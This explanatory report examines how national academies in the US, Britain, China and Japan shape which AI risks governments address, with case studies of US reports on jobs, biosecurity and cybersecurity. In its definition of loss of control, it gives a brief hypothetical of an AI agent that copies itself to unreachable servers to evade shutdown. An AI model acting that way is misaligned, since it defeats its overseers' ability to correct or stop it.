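# How National Academies Shape Which AI Risks Governments Take Seriously

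## What the academies are and how their influence can be judged

A national academy is a body of senior researchers who elect new members and have a recognised role in advising the state. Most countries with a large scientific establishment have at least one, and some have several. Membership is usually for life, and for many members it is only an honour. But governments also ask academies hard technical questions, such as how dangerous a pollutant is or whether a reactor design is sound, and over the past decade they have begun asking about artificial intelligence.

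Some leading AI researchers, including some academy members, argue that AI could cause mass death or lasting damage to whole societies. Others in the same academies see AI mainly as a source of economic growth, or worry about biased software and lost jobs. The view an academy presents to ministers depends on who asks for the advice, who writes it, how they describe the problem and what sort of body the academy is.

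### The academies of four countries

China has two national academies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), founded in 1949, is both an honorary society and a research organisation with around a hundred institutes. Its elected academicians belong to its Academic Divisions, which handle its advisory work. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), founded in 1994, has academicians but no institutes of its own. Both answer to the State Council, China's cabinet.

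The US National Academies are three honorary societies, for science, engineering and medicine, with a shared operating arm, the National Research Council. The science academy is the oldest and grew out of the Civil War. *An Act to Incorporate the National Academy of Sciences*, passed by Congress and signed by Abraham Lincoln in 1863, named fifty founding members, twelve of them with army or navy posts, and let them write their own rules and fill their own vacancies. In return, the Academy must investigate and report on any subject of science or art "whenever called upon by any department of the Government". The government covers the expenses but pays no fee. The other two academies were created a century later under the same charter. The National Research Council has a separate legal basis in an executive order of 1918, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code.

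Britain has four academies: the Royal Society for the natural sciences, the British Academy for the humanities and social sciences, the Royal Academy of Engineering, and the Academy of Medical Sciences. Japan has the Science Council of Japan, which represents researchers in every field, and the Engineering Academy of Japan, a smaller private association of engineers from universities and industry.

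| Academy | Legal basis | Main funding | Who chooses members | Can it start a study unasked? | Who receives the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | State institution under the State Council | Central government | Sitting academicians | Yes | Party and state leaders, ministries; often unpublished |
| Chinese Academy of Engineering | State institution under the State Council | Central government | Sitting academicians | Yes | Party and state leaders, ministries; often unpublished |
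| US National Academies | Act of Congress, 1863 | Federal contracts and grants | Sitting members | Yes, with its own or private money | The sponsor, Congress, agencies, the public |
| Royal Society | Royal charter, 1662 | Government grant, endowment, donations | Sitting fellows | Yes | Ministers, Parliament, the public |
| Royal Academy of Engineering | Royal charter, 1983 | Government grant, donations | Sitting fellows | Yes | Ministers, Parliament, the public |
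| British Academy | Royal charter, 1902 | Government grant | Sitting fellows | Yes | Ministers, Parliament, the public |
| Academy of Medical Sciences | Charity, founded 1998 | Government and charitable grants | Sitting fellows | Yes | Ministers, health bodies, the public |
| Science Council of Japan | Act of parliament | National budget | The prime minister, on the council's nomination, until a reform that took effect in October 2026; now the council | Yes | The government, the public |
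| Engineering Academy of Japan | Incorporated association | Dues and corporate supporters | Sitting members | Yes | Government, industry, the public |

The academies differ little in two of these columns. Sitting members choose new ones almost everywhere, including in China, and every academy may take up a subject that nobody has asked about. Academies in all four countries therefore have the formal right to raise a neglected danger. They differ in whether anyone pays for the work and who reads it. The last column also affects what outsiders can find out. American, British and Japanese advice is mostly published, while a Chinese academician's memo to the leadership may never become public, so finding few documents in China is poor evidence that no advice was given.

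### Are the American and British academies really tied to the state?

This report calls an academy "state-embedded" when law, money, appointments, commissions or direct access to leaders tie it to government. An American or British academician might well object to the term. The National Academy of Sciences' *Governing Documents* describe it as an independent body with its own governance, and the description has substance. According to the National Academies' account of their study process, the Academy's president makes the final decision on committee members, whatever the sponsor prefers, and sponsors have no control over a study once both sides have agreed on its task and budget.

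The academies can also act against the wishes of the sitting government. In August 2025 they announced a fast-track review of climate science while the Trump administration was planning to repeal the government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases harm health and the environment. The National Academies said that two of the Academy's own funds paid for the review. Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* called the self-funding a departure from the usual practice of answering requests from agencies or Congress.

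Officials do not dictate American reports, but the academies rely on government money for much of their work. The National Academy of Sciences' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that about $192 million of its $301 million in programme spending, nearly two thirds, went on contracts and grants with the US government. The second Trump administration then began cancelling science grants. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reports that National Research Council spending fell from $205 million to $189 million in 2025, and that spending on its direct work, which includes committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14%. The council lost more than fifty federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. An Academy spokesperson cautioned that a year's spending partly reflects older awards and does not show how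 many awards the government terminated, and the Academy ended the year with a small surplus. Still, Randy Schekman, who chairs one of its current studies, told Zhang that staff shortages had affected even work that private donors largely fund, and that the leadership had "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid antagonising the administration.

A dispute over a manual for judges gives a sharper test. The academies produce the manual with the Federal Judicial Center, the education arm of the federal courts, and the latest edition was the first to include a chapter on climate science. Republican attorneys general complained that the chapter's authors had taken sides against oil companies. The judicial center dropped the chapter early in 2026, but the academies kept it on their website. In July President Trump ordered officials to look at the academies' federal funding. *National Academies backtracks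 on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that within weeks the academies had taken the chapter down pending a review of how it came to be written.

Mogensen's *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual* quotes the Academy's stated reason, which was that questions about the process warranted an independent review. The academies also said that the validity of climate science was not at issue. That may be sincere, but the chapter's authors say it went through the same peer review as the rest of the manual, and the National Academies promise in *Principles and practices that guide our work* not to remove past reports that have passed their review. The order of events is hard to explain without the threat to funding. That threat remained in late September, when Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies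 continues to test the suspension* (2026) covered the continuing dispute over debarment, the procedure for shutting an organisation out of federal contracts and grants.

British dependence on government is milder. The government grant is large, but much of it goes to researchers as fellowships, so a minister who cut it to punish an unwelcome report would mostly be cutting the salaries of people who had nothing to do with the report. Ties are much closer in China, where the State Council appoints the president of CAS and is also the main customer for its advice. The American and British academies are among the more loosely tied to government. Their independence protects what a committee writes once it is at work, but does much less to protect the supply of commissions, which committees usually need in order to form.

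### Bodies that are not academies

The word "academy" in an institution's English name can be misleading, especially for China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and has no elected academicians in the sense relevant here. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a government-backed laboratory that develops large AI models.

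Both have said a good deal about AI risk. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the American and British AI safety institutes, describes a CAICT paper that discusses humans losing control of AI systems, as well as sexist stereotypes and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Beijing laboratory co-hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists that discussed "catastrophic or even existential risks". Anyone who credited this work to China's academies would think the academies were much more outspoken than they were.

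Some academicians also hold other influential posts, though. Gao Wen, who has spoken about severe AI accidents, is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory. An academician may advise the government personally, or as head of a laboratory, without committing the academy to a position. Britain has a related complication because its specialist body for testing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the AI Security Institute, is part of the government.

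### Misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. For example, someone might ask a model how to make a virus spread more easily and then follow the instructions.

Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its servers. Engineers try to shut the agent down, but it has already copied itself to machines they cannot reach and keeps running there. This can happen without anyone intending harm.

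Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or lasting, society-wide damage. Either misuse or loss of control can lead to harm on this scale. For instance, the virus in the first example could start a pandemic that kills millions. Most misuse does far less harm, such as when a fraudster clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account. Loss of control can also be minor, as when an agent runs up a huge computing bill before anyone can halt it. An academy report that discusses "misuse" may therefore not cover catastrophe at all.

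Official documents often list smaller and larger risks together. One Chinese standards committee, TC260, published a voluntary framework in 2024 that, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, covers bias and misinformation as well as easier access to biological weapons and loss of human control. Including a risk in such a list shows that someone thought of it, but is little evidence of how much anyone worried about it.

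### How experts shape what governments notice

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of influence that experts can have before any decision comes up. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems officials consider, rather than which solutions they choose. Framing is the choice of what kind of problem an issue is. If AI is treated as an industrial opportunity, the economics ministry takes charge and the natural questions are about investment and skills, whereas treating it as a threat to public safety leads other officials to ask what could go wrong and who would be liable. An academy can frame an issue without recommending anything, by choosing which disciplines to include on a committee and which chapters to plan.

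The campaign against autonomous weapons shows that getting an issue onto the agenda does not guarantee a change in policy. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how AI researchers helped get the weapons onto the programme of a United Nations arms-control forum in 2013 and later gathered 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers on an open letter. The subject stayed on the international agenda, but no ban had followed when Belfield wrote.

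Belfield explains such successes with the idea of an epistemic community, which the political scientist Peter Haas made standard in the early 1990s. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" about it. Its members must also share beliefs about what causes what, standards for what counts as valid evidence, and a policy they want adopted. The usual example is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists whose ideas contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

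Belfield lists five conditions under which expert communities are persuasive, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross. First, the issue has to be uncertain and prominent. Second, the experts need access to decision-makers and some understanding of them. Third, their field should have respected quantitative data, and goals that fit existing institutions. Fourth, it helps if the experts get involved early, or while the matter is still technical. Fifth, they must look more credible and more united than their rivals.

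Academies have very good access to governments and high credibility, which are the main reasons to expect them to have influence. They are less unified, partly by design. The US academies commit, in their statement of principles, to seeking a range of perspectives among committee members and reviewers. A committee on AI may therefore include one person who thinks loss of control is the central problem of the century and another who thinks the idea is science fiction. Such a committee is not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, however prestigious it is. An academy is better thought of as a place where several of these communities meet, and it will give its full support mainly to what they agree on.

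The demand for data creates a further difficulty. Belfield noted that campaigners against autonomous weapons lacked figures on humanitarian harm and would not have them until armies deployed the weapons. The problem is worse for catastrophic AI risk, because the decisive data would come only from a catastrophe. The US academies say that they will not take on work "for which an evidence base is insufficient". This rule is a sensible way to protect an institution's credibility, but applied strictly, it favours harms that have already happened often enough to count. A committee can avoid this problem by studying precursors, such as how models behave in tests or how past accidents unfolded, but somebody has to frame the question that way first.

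### A scale for uptake and four tests of influence

Governments can take a risk seriously to very different degrees. Four steps are enough to tell most cases apart:

1. A leader or senior official names the risk in a speech.
2. Officials write it into policy.
3. The government gives it staff, money or voluntary standards.
4. The law makes it the subject of a binding duty.

The TC260 framework is a voluntary standard, so it belongs at the third step. The same committee's work also includes a move in the other direction. An early draft of its technical standard for generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. When officials began to turn that standard into a more authoritative national one, the first draft of the national version left those risks out. The steps are only a rough guide to what a policy achieves, since a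 well-funded testing institute at step three may do more than a vague legal duty at step four.

Uptake by itself does not show that an academy had anything to do with it. Four tests help.

One way to judge an academy's influence is to check whether its advice came before the government took an interest in the risk. The publication date is a poor guide to this, because a ministry that commissions a study of a risk already has that risk on its agenda. The study may still influence how officials frame the risk or which solutions they consider, but the agenda was set earlier and probably elsewhere. Studies that an academy starts itself are therefore better evidence of whether it sets the agenda.

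The second test is whether a government document repeats an academy's wording. An unusual classification of risks that appears in an academy report and later in a government plan is much better evidence of influence than a common phrase such as "safe and trustworthy", which proves nothing because everyone uses it. A copied mistake is better still. Chinese texts need particular care because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Two documents can both use the word while one concerns runaway AI systems and the other censorship or hacking.

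One test of influence is whether the same people wrote both texts. Some statistical evidence suggests that personal connections matter. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) traced 230,737 scientific papers that intergovernmental organisations cited in policy documents between 2015 and 2023. In climate modelling, 258 scientists (0.62% of those with any policy citations) accounted for 30% of the cited literature. The study then matched these scientists' papers with papers by others on nearly identical topics. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the 258 scientists' papers and 28.1% of the matched papers.

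That gap is large, and it suggests that who wrote a paper matters as well as what it says, though the reason is unclear. The well-connected scientists may also write better or more usable papers, which matching by topic cannot rule out, and officials may add citations after they have made up their minds. The study also concerns bodies such as the World Bank and the World Health Organization, so it applies to national academies only by analogy. The concentration was weaker for AI, where the equivalent group made up 3.5% of cited scientists and Asatani and colleagues found no clear collaborative core among them. An academy's elite may have less influence on AI policy than its counterpart has on climate policy.

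The last test, which rules out the most claims, is whether something else could explain the policy. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, officials in many countries began to write about AI risk within months of one another. Some policies from this period followed academy reports, used similar wording and shared some authors with them, but might have appeared anyway. Company lobbying, a rival country's announcement or a well-publicised accident could also explain a policy. The best check is to compare the government with one that faced the same shock without the advice, or to look for a detail in the policy that only the academy had proposed.

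All four tests start from a piece of advice and look for its traces, so they will miss cases where an academy considered a study of catastrophic risk but declined it or never found a sponsor. Such cases also help set the agenda, and minutes, rejected proposals and staff recollections are about the only places where evidence of them might survive.

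## Who commissions academy advice in the United States

A full study by the US National Academies takes many months of staff time, and a federal agency usually pays for it, sometimes because Congress or the president has told the agency to commission the work. Among the Academies' recent AI publications, Congress asked for a study of AI and jobs, President Biden asked for one on AI and biological threats, and a private family fund paid for a third publication, on cyberattacks. The biological study dealt with a possible catastrophe because the White House wanted to know about it. Nobody asked for loss of control to be studied in any of the three.

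### From sponsor to published report

The Academies' main product is the consensus study, in which a committee agrees on findings and usually on recommendations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016) lists four stages: defining the study, choosing the committee, gathering evidence and drafting, and review. A risk can drop out at any stage, but defining the study matters most.

A National Academies study first needs a sponsor. The Academies state in their principles that their work "should have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act" on it. This helps avoid wasting volunteers' time on reports that nobody can use, but it favours risks that already belong to a department. The Pentagon deals with biological weapons and the Department of Labor with jobs, but no department is mainly responsible for keeping AI systems under human control. The Academies also try to avoid sponsors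 whom others may see as advocates for a particular policy. These might include charities that want stricter AI regulation, so some of those keenest to pay for a study of loss of control could be awkward sponsors.

Academy staff and board members then negotiate a "statement of task", a budget and a timetable with the sponsor. According to the National Academies, the statement "defines and bounds the scope of the study" and is also used to decide what expertise the committee needs. A panel of the National Research Council's governing board has to approve it, and the National Academy of Engineering notes that this review often leads to changes. The Academies therefore have a real chance to widen a sponsor's question at this stage. Widening it later is harder because every sponsor must agree to any substantial change, so a committee that decides halfway through that the biggest danger lies outside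 its task cannot expand the study on its own.

The Academies then choose a committee. Its members need not be elected members of the Academies, and most are not. The three AI publications have 25 authors in total, six of whom the Academies identify as elected members. Since 1997, the Federal Advisory Committee Act has applied to federally funded committees. According to CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, the law requires the Academies to seek a balance of views and to exclude scientists with direct conflicts of interest unless their expertise is essential and unavailable elsewhere.

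CSPI alleged serious breaches of both requirements. POGO (2021), a watchdog group, criticised a 14-member committee in a dispute over alleged overcharging by drug makers. Two members had disclosed conflicts and seven more had undisclosed ties. Campaign groups look for bad cases, so these examples do not show how common the problem is. The problem is acute for AI, though, because many of the people who best understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them. A committee would lose knowledge by excluding these people, but including them gives an interested industry a say in how the committee describes its products.

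The committee then reads the literature and hears from invited experts, mostly in public. It may hear from someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people, but that testimony affects the report only where it bears on the committee's assigned task. When members disagree about a risk, they tend to settle on milder wording.

Outside experts review the draft in confidence, without the committee knowing who they are. The National Academies ask them whether the report covers its statement of task "without exceeding it", whether the evidence supports its conclusions, and whether it handles sensitive policy issues with care. If a reviewer complains that the committee has overlooked a larger danger, but that danger lies outside the task, the committee has good grounds under the review criteria to leave it out. Volunteer monitors decide whether the committee has answered the comments well enough,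 and an internal office approves the report.

Neither the sponsor nor the public may see the report until it is finished. Academy staff then share it with federal agencies, Congress and the press. The delay protects the committee from a sponsor who dislikes its conclusions, but it also means that the officials who wanted the advice may have left office by the time it arrives.

A rapid expert consultation avoids much of this delay. A few named experts write it on a narrow question and the Academies review it, but the views remain the experts' own. Its drawback is that it contains no policy recommendations.

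### The study of jobs

Congress requested the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) in Section 5105 of the 2021 defense authorization act, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The National Science Foundation paid for the study. The committee had to study the "current and future impact" of AI on the American workforce and update a report from 2017. Under its statement of task, it would review what researchers knew about productivity, job stability, equity and income inequality, and describe open questions, research opportunities and gaps in the data, but would not provide recommendations.

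According to *CIV*, an online summary of Section 5105, Congress asked for a report with findings and recommendations within two years. The statement of task did not ask for recommendations. The report was also late. The National Academies record that the committee met in person in March 2023, when the two years had already passed, and the National Academy of Sciences released the report on 21 November 2024.

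The ten members of the National Academies committee on AI and jobs included the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and David Autor, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The committee found that AI was likely to raise productivity substantially over the coming decade. It cited estimates that annual productivity growth could rise from about 1.4% to 3%, but stressed that nobody knew how large the gains would be or when they would come. Wages might not rise with productivity, and workers who lost their jobs might not get the new ones. The committee also wanted much better data on how employers were using AI, some of it from private companies such as LinkedIn.

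The committee did consider the possibility that AI would outcompete people in nearly every domain. This was one of its three scenarios for the labour market, though it thought the scenario unlikely in the near future. In the final chapter of its National Academies report, the committee nevertheless proposed that governments plan for AI able to do most of the cognitive, emotional and physical tasks that workers do now. The consequences it wanted them to plan for were changes in wages, employment and the distribution of income.

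An AI system that could do nearly all human work would raise other questions that were outside the National Academies committee's assignment, including whether people could still correct it or shut it down. The committee acknowledged that AI had "profound implications" for democracy, geopolitics and national security, among other things, but set these aside as out of scope. Safety appears in the last of its 11 findings, alongside bias, privacy and national security, as a concern that affects how fast and how widely AI changes work. The committee therefore treated danger mainly as something that might slow adoption. The closing pages of its report describe AI as "a tool that is meant to be directed by humans", which assumes that humans will be able to direct it. Researchers who worry about loss of control doubt that assumption.

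The committee was barred from making recommendations, but it ended with a long list of "opportunities" for governments and others, many of which are effectively recommendations. The first is to support basic AI research, including work on explainability, safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The committee argued that markets provide too little basic research because society gains more from it than the company paying for it does. One item on a long list is a small result for AI safety, but it shows that a committee can include a subject at the edge of its task.

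### The study of biological threats

Biden's Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI safety, was signed in October 2023. It had the Defense Department contract the National Academies to study how AI affects biological risk, according to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The National Academy of Sciences added some of its own money to the study, which was published in 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to assess AI's potential to worsen chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

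The National Academies gave the committee three tasks. The first was to assess how AI could increase biosecurity risks, "including risks from generative AI trained on biological data", and recommend ways to reduce them. The second was to do the same for the use of government-held biological data, especially data on pathogens, to train AI models. The third was to assess how AI could make biological attacks and outbreaks less dangerous. The study was to focus on threats that spread from one host to another and could cause an epidemic or pandemic. It therefore dealt with a catastrophic AI risk, and it went through the Academies' process without trouble.

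Officials from the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the White House science office briefed the committee in June 2024 and said they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks. The committee held three public meetings between August and October. Speakers at the first included Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has warned of human extinction from AI, and the Nobel laureates David Baker and John Jumper. The report came out on 14 March 2025.

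Its main findings separate three things that an attacker might want to do. The National Academies committee found that:

- existing tools could design toxins, some of which might get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, though the harm would probably stay local;
- tools might help predict particular features that make an existing pathogen more harmful, but they lacked the data to model the whole problem well;
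- no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no biological dataset that would allow someone to train one.

Even a successful design would leave the attacker with the hard work of making the organism in a laboratory and testing it.

To keep up with the pace of change, the committee proposed an "if-then" strategy. Officials would decide in advance which new datasets and capabilities should worry them, watch for these, and assess the risk when one appeared. For example, if a large collection of viral sequences linked to epidemiological records became available, they would check whether anyone was using it to train models that predict how easily a virus spreads. This is a clever way to handle the shortage of evidence, because the committee only had to agree on what would count as a warning sign, not on how likely a disaster was.

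One such sign was a model that could reliably generate a new virus able to replicate. In September 2025, six months after publication, researchers reported that they had used AI models to design the genomes of working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers included Brian Hie, who had written the committee's background paper on AI models. The phages do not infect people, and the team used a known virus as a template, so this was far from designing a pandemic virus. But it showed that the finding about designing viruses from scratch could go out of date quickly, as the committee had expected.

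A larger gap in the report is that the committee treated general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude as outside its scope, except as possible future assistants for operating biological tools. The first part of the task did not obviously require this, since a chatbot that talks an amateur through growing a dangerous virus could surely increase biosecurity risk. The National Academies' acknowledgments thank the Defense Department for "guidance in forming the scope", so the sponsor had at least some part in setting it.

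There was a respectable reason for drawing the line there. Homeland Security already had its own assessment to do, and a presidential memorandum of October 2024 gave the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, the job of checking whether frontier models could speed up the development of biological weapons. The committee also used no classified information and said that it was not assessing threats. Still, the Academies' most authoritative publication on AI and pandemics leaves out the models that most people use, so its reassuring findings are not evidence about chatbots.

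Timing also limited what the report could do. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, two months before publication. The committee addressed its if-then recommendation to the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, and that summer the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name. The other six recommendations concerned research, outbreak monitoring, medical countermeasures and better biological data, so even an administration with no interest in AI catastrophe could act on them.

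### The consultation on cyberattacks

The third publication, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), began without a government client. It is a rapid expert consultation that the Academies released on 24 June 2026. Galvin (2026), writing for the Academies in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, reported that the Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund paid for it. The same fund supports a standing programme that lets the Academies respond quickly to new problems.

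The National Academies asked the authors how AI might shift the balance between attackers and defenders. The task covered using AI to find and fix software flaws, the weaknesses of AI systems themselves, AI's capacity to deceive people, and ways to measure whether cyber risk was rising. The Academies also asked what steps governments and companies might take, but ruled out formal findings, conclusions, recommendations or policy advice.

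According to the National Academies summary, attackers are expected to gain in the near term because AI can compress their work into fewer and faster steps, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and composing a convincing email. AI does less to speed up the work of defenders, who have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and repair systems without breaking them. An attacker also has to succeed only once. Over a longer period, according to the summary, the advantage could move to defenders, who can see the whole of their own networks and could use AI to test and repair them continuously.

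They argued that controlling who may use the most advanced models, restricting exports of AI hardware and limiting the distribution of models might all gain time, but were unlikely to be "comprehensive or durable" because openly available models would spread the same abilities. They expected long-term security to depend more on resilience. This argument is persuasive for software, which defenders can patch, but less so for other catastrophic risks. Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer than patching software, so a delay of a year or two might be worth much more there than in cybersecurity.

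The National Academies report came close to the subject of loss of control. Its opening chapter noted that generative AI systems offer no clear guarantees about their behaviour, that even experts may be unable to predict or explain what they do, and that AI agents now carry out multi-step tasks with growing autonomy. Researchers who fear loss of control start from the same facts, but the report drew conclusions about security: officials will struggle to measure risk, users may trust the systems too much, and errors or hostile manipulation can spread through automated work. It also warned of autonomous attacks on a scale that human defenders could not handle.

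The people involved were security specialists. Two authors work at universities, and the third, Paul England, is a consultant formerly at Microsoft. The National Academies also thank advisers from Google, a federal health research agency and the Texas Cyber Command, as well as reviewers who mostly work in computer security. The group had the right expertise for the question and answered it far faster than the jobs committee had answered Congress.

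### What the Academies have covered since 2023

Three publications are a small sample, so the table covers 30 items from the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* page. Of these, 28 are news items dated October 2023 to April 2026, and two are undated lead stories on recent events. The table counts each item once, under the main subject of its title. It includes reports, workshops, announcements and feature articles, and leaves out three older items from 2022.

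| Main subject | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI in scientific research | 7 | AI models for the Department of Energy |
| Energy and climate | 5 | Powering AI sustainably |
| Health and medicine | 4 | A code of conduct for AI in health care |
| Jobs and education | 3 | Retraining workers |
| Manufacturing, transport and semiconductors | 3 | Access to advanced chips |
| Security and reliability of AI systems | 3 | Machine learning in high-stakes settings |
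| General articles and interviews | 3 | How intelligent AI is |
| Biosecurity | 1 | The 2025 biological study |
| Government use of AI | 1 | State and local governments |

Only four of the 30 items are mainly about security, reliability or deliberate misuse, and two of them concern a single event in April 2026. No title mentions loss of control. The closest items to that topic are one on high-stakes machine learning and an interview with Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on alignment. Some of the health items also discuss risks, and someone else might put an item or two in different rows, but no reasonable sorting would make catastrophe a large part of the list.

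News items are a rough substitute for a full catalogue. The page has no entry for the release of the jobs report, for instance, and the cybersecurity consultation came later. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, gave the Academies' own selection on 24 September 2026. He began with public worry about the newest AI models, then named four pieces of work, on the responsible use of AI in research, the future of jobs, biotechnology and cybersecurity. The Academies presented this work as their contribution to the debate on AI safety. A study of loss of control would have been an obvious thing to mention, but the list does not include one.

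Its absence makes it unlikely that the Academies had published a major study of the subject by then. It is weaker evidence about work in preparation, because staff can spend months negotiating a task and a budget before they announce anything, and a study might have begun between September and December. Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Kearney that the Academies were "continually seeking opportunities" to explore how people can pursue AI safely.

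### Federal money and the choice of subjects

The National Research Council lost federal contracts and staff in 2025, which has made such opportunities harder to find. Zhang's figures do not show which subjects were most affected. But a smaller staff can develop fewer proposals, and speculative ones are the easiest to put off because nobody is waiting for them.

Politics can also influence which topics are studied without anyone cancelling a contract. The National Academies state in their principles that they expect their federally sponsored work to "evolve to reflect changing federal priorities, as it has with every administration." The biological study, for example, existed because one president cared about the risk, and his successor withdrew the order behind it before the committee's report was out. If a future president wanted a study of loss of control, the Academies could presumably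 do one under the same rules.

Private funders can also pay for academy advice, and the cybersecurity consultation shows that this can produce timely work on a serious danger. But a consultation with three authors and no formal recommendations cannot do what a committee of twelve does in a year, and no agency has promised to read the result. Still, a consultation on loss of control would not need much money or a federal client, so budget cuts cannot fully explain why the Academies' published list has nothing on the subject. Their requirement for sufficient evidence and their wariness of advocacy probably matter too.

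### Did the government act on the advice?

The government had asked for both of the commissioned studies, so neither can have put its subject on the government's agenda. The cybersecurity authors chose a subject that was already in the news, and their statement of task begins by citing "growing interest" in it. That leaves framing and the choice of solutions as the ways these studies could have had influence.

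The committee's if-then strategy for biosecurity is distinctive enough to trace, but recent policy has another clear origin. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a July 2026 White House policy on stopping high-risk life sciences research. That policy follows from Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which President Trump issued in May 2025. The order came two months after the Academies' report, but concern about risky virus experiments was much older than either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States still has no single overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the rules on certain listed pathogens and toxins. A general duty to guard against AI-designed pathogens has not reached the last step on the four-step scale of uptake.

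The White House issued an executive order on top AI models in the same month that the cybersecurity consultation appeared. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the order's voluntary framework, which would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. The consultation and the order both concern access to the best models, but Bliss and colleagues discussed how to keep powerful models away from attackers, whereas the order is about letting officials see them early. The timing also makes a connection less likely, because the consultation appeared only on 24 June and officials usually take weeks to draft an order. Bliss and colleagues may have talked to officials beforehand, and the order's drafting history or testimony to Congress might show whether those conversations influenced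 it.

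## How Chinese academicians helped make AI an industrial priority

Senior Chinese scientists have sometimes written directly to the country's leader, whereas an American academy usually needs a sponsor before it can give much advice. In March 1986 four members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, sent a private letter to Deng Xiaoping. RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009) describes them as leading weapons scientists and veterans of the missile and space programmes. They warned that decades of concentrating on the military had crippled civilian science, and that China had to join a "new technological revolution" or fall behind. They asked for an elite project on technologies from biotech to space research. Deng wrote on the letter, "Action must be taken on this now."

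Deng also told government departments to collect advice and start planning, according to China Daily's *Programs origin began at symposium in Hebei*, and the government launched the programme that November. It covered seven fields, and its name, 863, refers to the year and month of the letter. The two accounts agree on the order of events, but both are popular histories that present everyone involved favourably. Neither can show what Deng would have done without the letter. Chinese leaders already had another reason to worry about falling behind, because President Reagan had announced a huge research programme on missile defence in 1983.

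The preface to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国科学院院士咨询建议·第二十辑*, a volume of its members' advice to government, lists the 863 programme among the achievements of the academy's advisory work since 1955. The four scientists had proposed the programme in a private letter, so an institution can evidently count personal advice among its own achievements once that advice succeeds. Most of the other achievements in the preface also concern building up Chinese science or industry, from the national science plan of 1956 to a study of the rare-earth supply chain.

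### The AI 2.0 project

In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Engineering approved a large advisory project on a national strategy for "AI 2.0". Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and a former vice-president of the academy, led the project. Five groups studied branches of AI research, a sixth studied applications, and a seventh, also under Pan, combined the results. None of the groups was devoted to safety, law or ethics.

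Work began on 22 March 2016, a week after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) records that by 1 September the science ministry had commissioned the academy to draw up a medium- and long-term AI strategy running to 2030, and that the academy was setting up an expert committee to do it. This commission gave the academy far more power than an American committee, which submits its report and hopes an agency will use it. Ministries could still rewrite the academy's draft, and the State Council issued the final text, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in July 2017.

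The academy was also working with the industry ministry. In *走向新一代智能制造* ("Toward New-Generation Intelligent Manufacturing") (Zhou, 2018), Zhou Ji, then the academy's president, described a study that began in July 2016 and involved hundreds of academicians and other experts. The participants agreed that intelligent manufacturing was the main focus of Made in China 2025, the government's programme for upgrading China's factories.

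### Pan's article and the State Council's plan

Pan explained the ideas behind AI 2.0 in English at the end of 2016, in the academy's journal *Engineering*. AI had suffered its worst setbacks, argued Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, when it did not suit the information environment around it. Japan, for example, had spent $850 million on a computer that was supposed to reason, and an American project had tried to enter all of human common sense by hand. The internet, cheap sensors and big data had since changed that environment so much that AI was entering a new stage. Pan recommended five directions for Chinese research:

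- big-data intelligence, which turns large amounts of data into usable knowledge;
- crowd intelligence, in which many people solve problems together online, as on Wikipedia;
- cross-media intelligence, which combines text, images, sound and video;
- hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines work as one system;
- autonomous systems, such as driverless vehicles and automated factories.

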